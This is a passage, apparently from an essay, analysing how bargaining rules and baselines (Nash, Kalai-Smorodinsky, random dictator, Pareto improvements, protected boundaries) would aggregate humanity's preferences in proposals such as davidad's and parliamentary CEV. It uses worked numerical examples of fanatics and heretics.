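Kosoy hoped that such a bargain would give everyone at least a private utopia, as isolated from other people's utopias as they liked. Wei Dai asked what would happen if a large bloc wanted the AI to simulate someone in order to punish them, and only the victim and a few others objected. Kosoy conceded that Nash bargaining could be a problem for notorious people whom millions want to hurt. They would be better off than dead, but perhaps worse off than in a private utopia.

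Call one such person Victor. His private utopia is worth 1 to him and death is worth 0, and a plan can take away any fraction h of that value. Ten million other people also value their own utopias at 1, and each would gain a further hundred-thousandth from seeing Victor brought down to the level of death. With N equal to ten million, the Nash product is

(1 − h) × (1 + h/100,000)^N

The product of the gains is largest when Victor keeps only 1% of his good life. Each hater gains almost nothing, but the product multiplies all their gains together. Victor keeps something only because the product would fall to zero if he gained nothing over death.

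Kosoy expected Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining to do better, because it comes close to maximising the smallest gain any user gets. It gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so the number of people who hate Victor makes no difference, and in this example he keeps about 99.999%.

Kosoy added a caveat about enormous differences in people's largest possible gains, and an obsessive enemy may be such a case. Suppose Victor's enemy values her own utopia at 1 and his ruin at 99. If he is left alone, she gets only a hundredth of her largest possible gain. To give them both the same fraction, the rule requires him to give up almost half of his good life.

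| Victor's enemies | Victor keeps under Nash | Victor keeps under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million mild haters | 1% | 99.999% |
| One obsessive hater | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| Ten obsessive haters | 9.2% | 50.3% |

Kosoy was right that the second rule protects Victor from a crowd, but the choice of rule makes little difference against one sufficiently obsessive person.

### Improvements on the status quo

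In August 2023, davidad published *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which gives thirteen problems and a proposed solution to each. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* still bases its catalogue of problems on this list. Davidad's thirteenth problem is how to make plans for using powerful AI come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. The proposed solution was Nash bargaining with a random dictator as the baseline, meaning that if there is no deal, a person drawn by lot decides the outcome.

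Cederborg objected that the lottery might pick a fanatic who wants the AI to torture heretics. Davidad replied that the winner could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. Torture would make the heretics worse off than they would be without the AI, so the winner couldn't order it. The status quo determines which plans are allowed, and a lottery among the allowed plans is the baseline for the bargaining.

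Suppose Ada has 40 units today, Ben has 10, and the AI can raise their total to 200. If Ada wins the draw, she leaves Ben his 10 units and takes 190. If Ben wins, he leaves Ada her 40 and takes 160. On average, Ada gets 115 and Ben gets 85, so Davidad's version preserves Ada's current lead of 30 units. These averages add up to the full 200, so bargaining cannot improve on them for both. If the baseline were extinction, and neither placed any value on bare survival, they would get 100 each.

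Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention "doing nothing" as a possible disagreement point. This is harder to define for a whole planet than for one person making a decision. A world without superintelligence would go on changing for decades, and the designer has to stipulate that nobody in it builds one. If Kosoy is right about what would happen without an aligned AI, davidad's baseline guarantees people a life that was never available to them. That minimum is much better than death, but fewer plans can meet it for everyone.

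### How one or two people can block everything

Allowing only Pareto improvements gives everyone a veto. Under the extinction baseline, a single person could block every plan with survivors if they sincerely prefer that nobody exist, perhaps because a world without people is a world without suffering. They would consider any such plan worse than the baseline, and would accept only extinction or something they consider just as good.

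Neither bargaining rule avoids this problem. If even one person cannot gain, the Nash product is always zero, and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining has no possible gain to give that person a fraction of.

Under the status quo baseline, this person may be less of an obstacle, since the status quo already has people in it. Cederborg's example for this baseline is Gregg and Jeff, who are both deeply committed to punishing heretics but disagree about who the heretics are. Between them, they consider everyone a heretic. The argument then runs as follows:

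1. Take any plan that makes somebody's life better than it would have been without the AI. Call this person Carol.
2. Carol is a heretic in the eyes of Gregg or Jeff.
3. Whichever of them thinks so considers the plan worse than having no AI, and no other benefit will change his mind.
4. The plan is therefore not a Pareto improvement.

Punishing Carol instead would satisfy one of the men but make her worse off, so that is not a Pareto improvement either, and no plan that improves anyone's life can pass.

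Cederborg also has a version that needs only one fanatic and one heretic. The fanatic believes a powerful AI has a duty to punish this heretic, and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. The heretic refuses to be punished. Every AI either punishes the heretic or doesn't, so one of the two always objects.

In a later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg concludes that nothing a powerful AI could do, including staying inactive, would be a Pareto improvement for a large group of people. An inactive AI would still fail to punish heretics. Cederborg therefore calls the restricted lottery incoherent, because the delegates would have no options to vote on. "Useless" may be a fairer word, since the definition makes sense even though no plan meets it.

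One commenter accepted the argument and suggested moving the baseline to a world where the AI exists but does nothing. The fanatic could then no longer object to the AI's existence, because it would be part of the baseline. Cederborg replied by describing a slightly different fanatic, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. This fanatic doesn't object to the new baseline, but does object as soon as the AI does something without punishing the heretic. The commenter found this second fanatic less convincing, and it does seem more contrived, but the test depends only on whether such a person exists.

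Making the baseline worse doesn't necessarily help. Cederborg imagines one in which the AI makes everybody feel as if they were on fire for as long as possible. If Gregg and Jeff are extreme enough, they will veto any relief, because it would always help someone whom one of them wants to suffer. A single terrible world can fail as a baseline because Gregg may approve of it. The maximin baseline avoids this problem by setting his floor at the world he likes least.

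### One person in 100 million

The Pareto test seems reasonable in ordinary life because few of us have met anyone like Gregg. Suppose one person in 100 million has a preference that blocks every plan. A group of 1,000 has about a one in 100,000 chance of including such a person, but among 8 billion people we should expect about 80. If these preferences occur independently, the chance that nobody has one is about e^−80, or roughly 2 in 10³⁵.

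They could be far rarer and still cause trouble. Even at a rate of one in 8 billion, the chance that at least one exists is about 63%.

These figures depend on the assumption that people with absolute objections exist at some steady rate, which nobody has measured. A commenter on Cederborg's work cited a survey in which over 16% of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Over 20% said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked got two. Respondents face no consequences for such answers, and the second group is expressing a willingness to trade. The survey is decent evidence that hostile preferences are common, but it provides little evidence about how many people would refuse every possible trade.

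Cederborg argues that when economists call a policy a Pareto improvement, they ignore anyone who would be upset to see heretics prosper. This does no harm because such people have no veto over economic policy. Under davidad's proposal, those people would have a veto, and a perfect delegate would use it.

### When improvements exist but favour the hater

Another of Cederborg's examples has only two parties. Bob wants heretics to suffer and considers half of humanity heretics. Dave is an altruist who wants people to have the best possible lives. Both prefer some plans to the status quo, but all of those plans make life much better for non-heretics and worse for heretics.

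Suppose everyone's life is worth 50 today, on a scale where 0 is no better than not existing, and the AI could raise anyone's life to 150. Dave cares about the average, and Bob wants only for heretics to fare badly. Both are happy to raise the non-heretics to 150. Dave will accept anything down to −50 for the heretics, because the average would still be 50. Bob will accept nothing above 50 for them. If Bob wins the draw, heretics get −50. If Dave wins, he has to leave them at 50, because any improvement in their lives would make Bob worse off. Heretics get 0 on average across the two possible outcomes, and both bargaining rules also give them 0.

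Heretics therefore lose everything that made their lives worth living, even though an altruist had half the say. If Bob had been indifferent to them, Dave could have given them 150 without making anyone worse off.

A bleaker status quo makes this worse. If everyone's life is worth only 10 without the AI, the non-heretics gain 140 each, which gives Dave more to trade away. The compromise then puts heretics at −60. Cederborg worries about a baseline that is bad for everybody because an outcome can include almost any cruelty and still improve on it.

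The heretics would veto all this if they were parties to the bargain. But if everyone is a party, people like Gregg and Jeff can block every plan, while anyone left out has no protection from those included.

### Buying the objectors off

One reply is that people with hostile preferences also want other things. *Gains from trade through compromise* describes two value systems that oppose each other on one question but share a goal. The side that cares more about the shared goal can compensate the other by accepting a loss on the disputed question.

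A commenter made a similar case to Cederborg using an example about cakes. Nine heretics and one fanatic have twenty new cakes to share, and the fanatic minds a cake going to a heretic exactly as much as losing one. If the fanatic gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, all ten are better off. The commenter argued that such deals probably exist in the real world, because fanatics and heretics already trade with each other.

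But the fanatic needs at least as many cakes as all the heretics together, however many heretics there are. If the world contained 80 such fanatics who didn't begrudge each other anything, everyone else would get at most 1/81 of the cake. If the fanatics minded a heretic's cake only a thousandth as much as losing one of their own, the 80 of them would need about 7%. Compensating people for mild hostility therefore takes little cake, but the share they need rises very quickly as their hostility grows.

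Cederborg answers that some people cannot be compensated at all. The fanatic considers an AI that spares heretics unethical whatever else it does, just as someone who commits a murder remains a murderer whatever they do afterwards. This attitude is coherent, and milder forms of it are common.

The AI could also offer Gregg a lottery, in which Carol gets a wonderful life but with a small chance of punishment instead. If punishment is 100 times as bad for her as the wonderful life is good, she will accept a chance of up to 1 in 101. Gregg will accept those odds only if he dislikes a lenient AI no more than a hundredth as much as he likes seeing her punished, both compared with having no AI. So even with lotteries there may be no deal, and any deal they do reach will include a real chance of something horrible happening to Carol.

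### Changing their minds

Under CEV, the delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes. The wish to punish heretics might not survive extrapolation, especially if it depends on false beliefs. The commenter with the cakes also found the fanatic's position confused, since heretics go unpunished today and the AI would leave things as they are. Cederborg replied that the fanatic objects to letting an unethical AI determine the fate of the world, even though heretics go unpunished with or without it.

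Extrapolation would also have to change the minds of almost all objectors. If it changed the minds of 99% of them, the chance that at least one of the expected 80 remained would still be about 55%. For a 99% chance that none remained, it could fail on only about one objector in 8,000.

Longer reflection might even produce new objectors. In the discussion of Kosoy's proposal, Joe Collman doubted that extreme moral views are associated with low intelligence. He expected a wider range of them among clever and creative people, who can reason their way to positions that nobody absorbs from their culture. The wish for a world without people looks like such a position.

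Cederborg warns against looking for a method of extrapolation that reliably makes people like Gregg harmless, because the same method would apply to everyone and could have unforeseen side effects. With such a method, Gregg's delegate would also no longer represent Gregg.

### Filtering out outliers

Kosoy accepted that a bargain with everyone might need to filter out some outliers, since a few people could be insane enough to make any worthwhile agreement impossible. Collman thought this almost certain but could see no principled rule for the filtering, partly because there is more than one way to remove the people who prevent agreement.

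Suppose Gregg and Jeff each object only to improvements in the lives of people he considers heretics, and the rule is to remove as few people as possible until some improvement exists. Removing either man opens up improvements for everyone the other doesn't consider a heretic. Both choices satisfy the rule, so an arbitrary choice between them determines which part of humanity can benefit from the AI. The rule is even worse with one fanatic and one unwilling heretic, because it could just as well remove the heretic as the fanatic, and the AI would then be free to punish the heretic.

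Filtering out hateful people, which seems more promising, would still miss many of those who can block an agreement. Cederborg gives the example of two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Each believes that whoever has the power must use a certain pile of stones to rebuild a temple, but they have different temples in mind. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than see an AI put them to the wrong use. Neither wishes anyone harm, and either demand would be easy to meet on its own.

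A third option is to exclude anyone who is too willing to let the bargaining fail. Collman worried that, under the extinction baseline, this would also exclude altruists who fear that a badly run future could contain enormous suffering. Kosoy was content to limit the influence of people who would actually choose extinction to prevent suffering, and doubted there were many. That is a defensible judgment about whose ethics should count, but the people it excludes would presumably disagree.

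Any rule that removes people from the bargain takes away the guarantee that the baseline was supposed to give them. Kosoy later proposed changing the preferences that enter the bargain, which greatly reduces the need to remove anyone.

### Allowing small losses

Davidad's list asks only for plans "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements, which leaves room for some people to lose a little. Because utility has no natural unit, a designer would have to define "a little". One option is 1% of the distance between the outcomes each person considers best and worst. This would stop mild grudges and trivial disappointments from blocking many plans.

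A small tolerance for losses does almost nothing about absolute objections. Suppose someone who wants nobody to exist ranks extinction best and a flourishing humanity worst. If they may lose at most 1% of the difference in value between the two, a lottery between them can give humanity at most a 1% chance of flourishing. A tolerance large enough to overrule this person would, if applied to everyone, leave everybody else with very little protection.

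The designer could limit the number of losers instead. Allowing one person in a million to end up worse off would permit 8,000 losers out of 8 billion people, more than enough to include the 80 who would block everything. But this rule doesn't limit how much each of the 8,000 can lose, and they don't have to be fanatics. Victor would likely be one of them, because ten million people would each slightly enjoy his ruin.

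Measuring losses by well-being, regardless of people's own preferences, would protect Victor and disregard Gregg's outrage. Davidad's list requires plans to be improvements "from a depersonalized well-being perspective", but it also requires them to be improvements by people's own standards. Dropping the second requirement would remove Gregg's veto, but it would also remove everyone else's right to decide what counts as a loss.

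## A random person as dictator: the parliamentary version of CEV

PCEV uses the same lottery as davidad's proposal but doesn't restrict the winner to Pareto improvements. Nobody has a veto, so people like Gregg and Jeff can't block every plan. But the winner could do anything to everyone else, and the delegates have to bargain with that in mind.

### A parliament of moral theories

The parliamentary model began as a way for one person to handle moral uncertainty. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) asked how you should act if you don't know which moral theory is correct. He suggested, in an idea developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, that you imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable you think it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Suppose you give 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism,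 which tells you to maximise everyone's total happiness. You would live mostly for yourself, but you might donate part of your income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates care so much about those risks that they would give up their influence on other questions in exchange.

With ordinary majority voting, the egoist delegates could ignore the others. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which makes even a tenth of the votes worth bargaining for. In reality the option with the most votes always wins, so an unlucky draw never decides the outcome.

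*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) applies the method to Kira's choice between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates think only human welfare matters and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty care about pigs but not clams, twenty object only to pork, and ten insist on the curry because they care about clams as well. If the delegates believe the lottery will decide the outcome, each group wants to get rid of votes for the dish it considers worst. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

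They note that this lottery is mathematically similar to "Random Dictator", but they avoid the name because their delegates bargain before they vote, so the winning ballot may be for a compromise. The name fits well enough in bargaining theory, since it describes what happens if the delegates reach no compromise.

### From theories to people

When the parliament represents everyone alive, as in Arbital's entry on CEV, the pretended lottery has several attractions as a baseline. Everyone has the same one-in-8-billion chance of becoming dictator, regardless of wealth or military power. Nobody has to forecast a war, because the baseline depends only on what each person would do with complete power. Bluffing gains nothing, since a perfect delegate votes for what its client really wants.

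The lottery also gives majorities a reason to compromise with minorities. A group of 80 million people, 1% of humanity, has a 1% chance of getting its way entirely, and the other 99% should be willing to concede something to avoid that. Deals should also be easy to find, because a selfish person has only a tiny chance of owning the whole world under the lottery, and most people would much rather have a comfortable share of it for certain.

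Newberry and Ord found that a parliament that votes on each issue separately can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A single vote on everything avoids this, but it is far too complicated for a human. It would suit a superintelligence better, and in Cederborg's analysis of PCEV the delegates vote once, on which successor AI to build. Each delegate therefore votes for a complete plan for the future, which can include anything the AI could do to anyone.

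### Fanatics and heretics

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic and sincerely want the AI to inflict the maximum punishment on heretics, hurting them as much as it can. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of some lesser punishment. The heretics just want a good future.

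If the two sides make no deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment and everyone else votes for the good future. The fanatics would lose an ordinary count by billions of votes, but the heretics' delegates must act as if any of the fanatics' few votes could be the one drawn. The only way to change those votes is to offer the fanatics something better than a tiny chance of the maximum punishment.

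The lesser punishment is such an offer, so both sides vote for it. The vote is almost unanimous, and the AI punishes nearly everyone on Earth. The heretics have accepted a real punishment to protect themselves from a lottery that was never going to be held.

Suppose there are eight fanatics among 8 billion people, a share of one in a billion. For each heretic, a good future is worth 1, having nothing is worth 0, and the maximum punishment is 10¹² times as bad as the good future is good. Without a deal, a heretic's expected loss is

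1/1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000

This is 1,000 times the value of the good future. The heretics' delegates will therefore accept any certain punishment that lowers each heretic's utility by less than 1,000, if the alternative is no deal.

In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for every heretic, makes them minds that the heretic cares about as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The delegates could accept even this if a clever AI could think of something far worse. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg concludes more generally that the more harm people want to inflict, the more power PCEV gives them. Someone who wants to inflict a minor harm can ask for only a minor concession in return for not voting for it.

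*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion, quotes Bostrom as wanting to forbid blackmail among the delegates. Such a ban wouldn't help here, because the fanatics are not blackmailing anyone. They would vote for the maximum punishment even if nobody offered them anything. Cederborg's fix keeps the lottery and changes which preferences count.

### What the fanatics would settle for

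A deal also has to suit the fanatics. If we score the good future as 0 for them and the maximum punishment as 1, their one-in-a-billion chance is worth a billionth. They accept a lesser punishment only if

value of the certain lesser punishment > 1/1,000,000,000

Suppose first that the two sides' utilities are linear and exactly opposed, so that fanatics gain one unit of satisfaction for every unit heretics lose. The lottery is then worth 1,000 units to the fanatics, so they refuse any certain punishment below that, and the heretics refuse any above it. No deal is better than the lottery for both sides.

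*The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, by Greaves, gives a milder case with the same structure. You are 90% confident that eating meat is fine and slightly preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. With only those two options and the lottery as the baseline, Nash bargaining recommends the lottery itself, so you eat meat with 90% probability. A real lottery would leave the heretics with a one-in-a-billion chance of the maximum punishment. Under PCEV, delegates only bargain as if there will be a lottery. The votes are then counted, and the good future wins by a large margin. Oddly, the danger therefore comes from fanatics who are willing to make a deal, since those who refuse to compromise get nothing.

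Even with such fanatics, Cederborg's argument shows only that the heretics would accept a terrible punishment if their sole alternative were no deal. They could make a better offer. Suppose the fanatics value the lesser punishment half as much as the maximum. The heretics could have nine of their 8 billion delegates vote for the lesser punishment, in return for the eight fanatics doing the same. The fanatics would then see 17 chances in 8 billion of something half as good as their favourite outcome, which beats eight chances of the favourite. Everyone else would vote for the good future, and it would win.

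How harsh the deal is depends on how the fanatics value different punishments and on the bargaining rule, which Bostrom left open. Let s be the loss to each heretic, and suppose the fanatics' satisfaction grows in proportion to some power of s. If the power is 1, the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. With a power below 1, extra cruelty adds less and less to the fanatics' satisfaction, so they are more willing to settle.

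| Fanatics' satisfaction grows with | Least punishment they accept | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| s^0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 382 |
| s^0.75 | 1 | 1 | 452 |
| s^0.9 | 100 | 100 | 539 |
| s | 1,000 | no gain from a deal | no gain from a deal |

A loss of 1 cancels the value of a good future. Nash bargaining keeps the punishment close to the least that the fanatics will accept, because the product it maximizes has billions of factors for the heretics and only eight for the fanatics. This makes the fanatics nearly harmless in the first row, but in the third row heretics still lose 100 times what a good future is worth.

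Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining does much worse because it takes no account of how many people want something. This protected Victor from a crowd of enemies, but it also means that the method fails to protect billions of heretics from eight fanatics.

The good result for Nash bargaining in the first row is also fragile. If the maximum punishment were 10¹⁸ times as bad as a good future is good, the same fanatics would get a punishment of about 1.9, which would leave each heretic worse off than with nothing. The result also depends on counting every heretic separately. If the fanatics and the heretics bargained as two parties with equal power, the Nash punishment would be 333. Participants in the Polymath discussion disagreed about whether a theory's number of delegates, which has already shaped the baseline, should count again in the bargaining.

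### How bad can a punishment be?

All these figures rely on a punishment a trillion times as bad as a good future is good. Such a ratio describes the risks a person would accept. If you would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of the worst fate an AI could devise to get a good future instead of nothing at all, then that fate is less than a billion times as bad for you as the good future is good, and eight fanatics could not make your delegate give up all of that future.

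If everyone's utilities are bounded, so that no fate is worse than some fixed limit, the fanatics' leverage is bounded too. The heretics will never accept a guaranteed punishment if their loss from it exceeds the loss from the worst possible fate multiplied by the fanatics' share of the votes. With a ratio of 100 instead of a trillion, eight fanatics could extract at most about a ten-millionth of a good future from each heretic.

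Cederborg's horrifying lesser punishment therefore requires the heretics themselves to consider the maximum punishment about a billion times worse. A superintelligence could certainly design something worse than any human can imagine, but the strength of people's preferences may still have a limit. Nobody knows whether it does, or where that limit would be. Relying on a low limit would be rash, especially since the ratio can be much smaller when there are more fanatics.

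### Yudkowsky's note on "spoilants"

In a 2023 note added to the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's criticism. He calls agents "spoilants" if they sincerely prefer to invert other people's utility functions, or if their wishes happen to have much the same effect. He attributes their power to what he calls negative skew, meaning that with the same resources, an opponent can make you 100 units worse off while a friend can make you at most one unit better off.

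Its example has 1% of the population wanting Hell for everyone but themselves, where Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. An ordinary person's expected payoff without a deal is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Having nothing is worth 0, which is slightly better. The 1% can therefore demand that all resources be used their way, and the other 99% would still prefer this to the lottery. Half as many spoilants could demand about half of the future. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, 1% could demand no more than 2%. Most of the spoilants' power therefore comes from Hell being so much worse than Heaven is good, and reducing people's capacity for extreme suffering would reduce that power.

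As with the fanatics, the 1% would not necessarily get everything they could demand. Yudkowsky still considered the flaw more than enough reason to abandon the random-dictator baseline. The note adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that ordinary humans probably shouldn't have been trying to implement it anyway.

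The same entry describes a safeguard that might catch the problem, though Yudkowsky designed it for a different worry, that 90% of humanity might turn out to endorse a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. Under the safeguard, the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project get a yes-or-no vote on the result for humanity. If they vote no, the AI works out a fallback version that leaves out any part of people's extrapolated decision-making that would disregard everyone else if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that as well, the AI shuts down safely.

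The contributors would presumably reject a plan to punish nearly everyone, and the fallback would then exclude the fanatics. But if the contributors vote in the same kind of parliament, a fanatic among them has the same leverage. One fanatic in a project of 1,000 people has a share of 0.1%, a million times the combined share of eight fanatics among 8 billion people. The safeguard also leaves the baseline unchanged, so a concession just mild enough for the contributors to accept would still get through.

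### Five people, a cake and a spanking

The astronomical numbers make the argument easy to dismiss. A reviewer of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggested a smaller version with five people and two goods, cake and spanking, where one of the five is a sadist. The reviewer gave no figures, but they are easy to supply.

The cake has 20 slices, and each person gains 1 unit of utility per slice they eat. Four of the five people would share it equally, with four slices each and no spanking. The sadist would eat the whole cake and have the other four spanked, which the sadist would enjoy as much as 10 more slices. For each of the four, being spanked is as bad as losing 20 slices.

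Under the lottery, one of the four wins 80% of the time and the sadist wins 20% of the time. The expected payoffs are

Each of the four: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−20) = −0.8

The sadist: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2

The baselines add up to 6, which leaves a surplus of 14. Nash bargaining splits this equally, 2.8 each. The sadist ends up with 12 slices and the other four with two each, and nobody gets spanked. The four would even have accepted no cake, since 0 is better than their baseline of −0.8.

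By comparison, someone greedy but not sadistic, who would take the whole cake without hurting anyone, would get 7.2 slices, and the others would get 3.2 each. The sadist therefore gets 4.8 extra slices for being sadistic, even though no one is spanked.

| How much each of the four minds a spanking | Sadist's slices | Slices for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 slices | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| 20 slices | 12 | 2 |
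| 50 slices | 16.8 | 0.8 |

The rows differ only in how much the victims dislike being spanked, not in how much the sadist enjoys it. The more the victims dislike it, the more cake they lose. So the problem appears at ordinary scales and under Nash bargaining, without fanatics, hells or unbounded utilities. It is less severe here because the sadist also likes cake, so the four victims can give the sadist cake instead, whereas Cederborg's fanatics accept only punishment.

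### Without the lottery, 51% can do anything

An obvious fix is to drop the imagined lottery. Eight fanatics would then have eight votes out of 8 billion, and nobody would need to offer them anything. Cederborg's objection in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* starts from the Condorcet criterion, a standard requirement in voting theory that an option should win if it would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote.

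Now suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and would find it slightly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their favourite option beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so every voting rule that meets the criterion must choose it. This holds even if the pleasure is worth only a thousandth of a good future to each member of the majority and the punishment is as bad for each victim as losing a trillion good futures. Letting the parliament choose lotteries doesn't help. Under the researcher Scott Garrabrant's version of the criterion, which covers lotteries, the winning lottery gives the majority its favourite outcome with certainty.

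Elections in real countries rarely go this way, partly because courts and constitutions limit what the winners can do. A majority that cares only slightly about persecuting a minority also won't risk a civil war over it. A sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk, because the minority has no way to resist.

The pretended lottery solves this problem well because it gives the minority a 49% chance of imposing its favourite outcome, with no regard for the majority's wishes. No sane majority would run that risk for a slight pleasure, so it would drop the idea. But the chance of dictating that protects 49% of humanity from the rest also gives the eight fanatics their leverage.

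A designer could try a compromise, such as a lottery that ignores any option with less than 1% of the votes. This would stop the eight fanatics, but it would also remove protection from a people of 50 million, who make up only about 0.6% of humanity. A group of spoilers just above the threshold would still keep its power. A threshold based on size alone can't separate small groups that need protection from those that threaten others.

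### Why it worked better for moral theories

Newberry and Ord present resistance to fanaticism as an advantage of the parliament. A theory's number of delegates depends only on how probable you think it is, so it can't gain influence overall just by assigning extreme importance to more decisions. But a theory can still gain influence if the outcome it ranks highest is dreadful by the standards of all the others, because the other delegates will make concessions to avoid that outcome.

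Cederborg accepts that a theory holding that others should suffer would dominate Bostrom's parliament too, but thinks it very unlikely that anyone trying to resolve their moral doubts would give such a theory any credence. Utilitarianism and egoism disagree about what you should do with your income, but neither holds that the other's followers should suffer. Among billions of people, however, Cederborg is certain that some want to hurt others. You can also choose which theories to include in your own parliament, while PCEV has to include everyone.

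Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the choice of baseline as an open question even for moral theories. Theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks failed. One candidate is the lottery, with each theory's chance equal to its probability. Another is the "anti-utopia point", which gives each theory its worst available outcome. If there are only two options and two theories that rank them differently, Nash bargaining from this point gives the same result as the lottery.

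They prefer to count only Pareto-optimal options when calculating the anti-utopia point, because otherwise adding an absurd option could change the result. Their example is a grant application to inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraine. Nobody would fund it, but including it would give one theory a much lower worst case. In a parliament of people, the restriction would not exclude the maximum punishment, which is Pareto optimal because the fanatics prefer it to everything else.

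A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested starting from the life of a typical person, who is kind to their family, cheats a little on their taxes and doesn't murder anyone. Another replied that the lottery is the natural baseline because, under the model's rules, it decides the outcome if nobody trades. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's rules, but it doesn't give a designer any reason to adopt them for bargaining among people.

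Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also work out when an improbable theory can determine the choice. Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer but gives a 1% probability to a theory on which helping them matters enormously. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use 1% for cases of this kind.) She can live an ordinary life or devote her life to insects. Suppose that, according to the insect theory, the baseline is about as good as the ordinary life. Nash bargaining then chooses devotion to insects if, according to common sense, the drop from devotion to the baseline is more than about 99 times the drop from the ordinary life to devotion.

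The same arithmetic gives a 1% minority of spoilants its power when Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. In both cases, a small minority wins because it can tolerate a baseline that is terrible for everyone else. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt couldn't say whether real moral dilemmas meet the condition, partly because they found no compelling way to choose the baseline.

They tentatively prefer to avoid bargaining. Their favoured method rescales the theories' scores to have similar spreads across the options, then adds them up, weighted by each theory's probability. This needs no baseline, but Cederborg shows that it also fails when applied to people. Suppose the AI has M options, and an ordinary person considers half of them good and half bad. If we rescale everyone's scores to a variance of 1, this person's scores are +1 and −1. Bob likes exactly one option and considers all the others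 equally worthless, so rescaling puts his favourite about √M above the rest.

If Bob's favourite is bad for all 8 billion other people, they lose 2 points each compared with a good option, or 16 billion in total. Bob outweighs them once M exceeds about 2.6 × 10²⁰. Even a pack of cards can be shuffled in far more ways than that, and a successor AI can be designed in more ways still. Bob can outweigh everyone else whether or not he is hostile to anybody.

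Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* starts from a different intuition about charity. If you aren't sure which of several moral theories is right, you could split your donations among the charities they recommend, in proportion to your confidence in each theory. Applied to people instead of theories, this would mean giving everybody an equal share of the world's resources rather than an equal chance of controlling all of them. The eight fanatics would then have a billionth of the resources between them, and the heretics would have to fear only what the fanatics could do with that share.

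## Protected boundaries as the fallback

Giving everybody an equal share of the world would protect the heretics only if the fanatics couldn't use their own share to harm anyone else. In ordinary life, skin, walls and borders provide some of this protection. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) proposes using such boundaries to choose the baseline. If there were no deal, each party would carry on within the boundaries that already protect it.

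Critch uses "boundary" to mean something that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a network firewall or a national border. Such a boundary can't exist only in the opinion of whoever is inside it.

### Why a fallback needs protection

Critch starts from the problem that game theory predicts very little when people deal with each other repeatedly or can make commitments, because a huge range of outcomes can then be stable. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining narrow the range to one outcome, but both need a fixed baseline.

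In practice, a person's fallback if a negotiation fails often depends on how they behave during it. Someone who makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, for example, might be arrested instead of going home. Nash addressed this in 1953 by letting the parties choose their threats. Critch instead considers what could keep a fallback fixed, and concludes that a walk-away price means something only if there is a safe place to walk away to. For many people that place is their home, so norms such as minding your own business and leaving people alone in their homes make bargaining simpler everywhere else too.

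To find the baseline, Critch looks for protections that exist before the talks begin. The simplest is a strong physical barrier. Without one, a social convention may protect the boundary. If there is no convention either, the parties might still have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing who they would be, which Critch suggests could count as an acausal agreement.

A shared convention can protect a boundary without a physical barrier. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* quotes the economist David Friedman, who puts up with a neighbour's ugly flowers but retaliates if the neighbour dumps garbage on his lawn. If the neighbour demands a modest payment for not playing the trumpet at 3 a.m., Friedman refuses, even if going to court would cost more. On this view, property lines mark where everyone expects others to start fighting back, so a neighbour who knows this has little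 reason to cross them.

### Two neighbours

Suppose Ada and Ben are neighbours, and each can grow 30 units of food alone. If they share tools and labour, they can grow 100 together. If both homes are secure, the baseline is (30, 30). They split the extra 40 units equally and get 50 each.

Now suppose Ben's door has no lock. If the talks fail, Ada will take 20 of his 30 units, losing 5 of her own in the process. That would leave her with 45 and him with 10. The gain from working together is now 100 − 55 = 45 units, so Ada ends up with 67.5 and Ben with 32.5. Ben gets 17.5 units less than he would with a lock, even though Ada never breaks in.

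| Ben's home | Baseline (Ada, Ben) | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 30, 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Breaking in costs Ada 5 units | 45, 10 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Breaking in costs Ada 19 units | 31, 10 | 60.5 | 39.5 |

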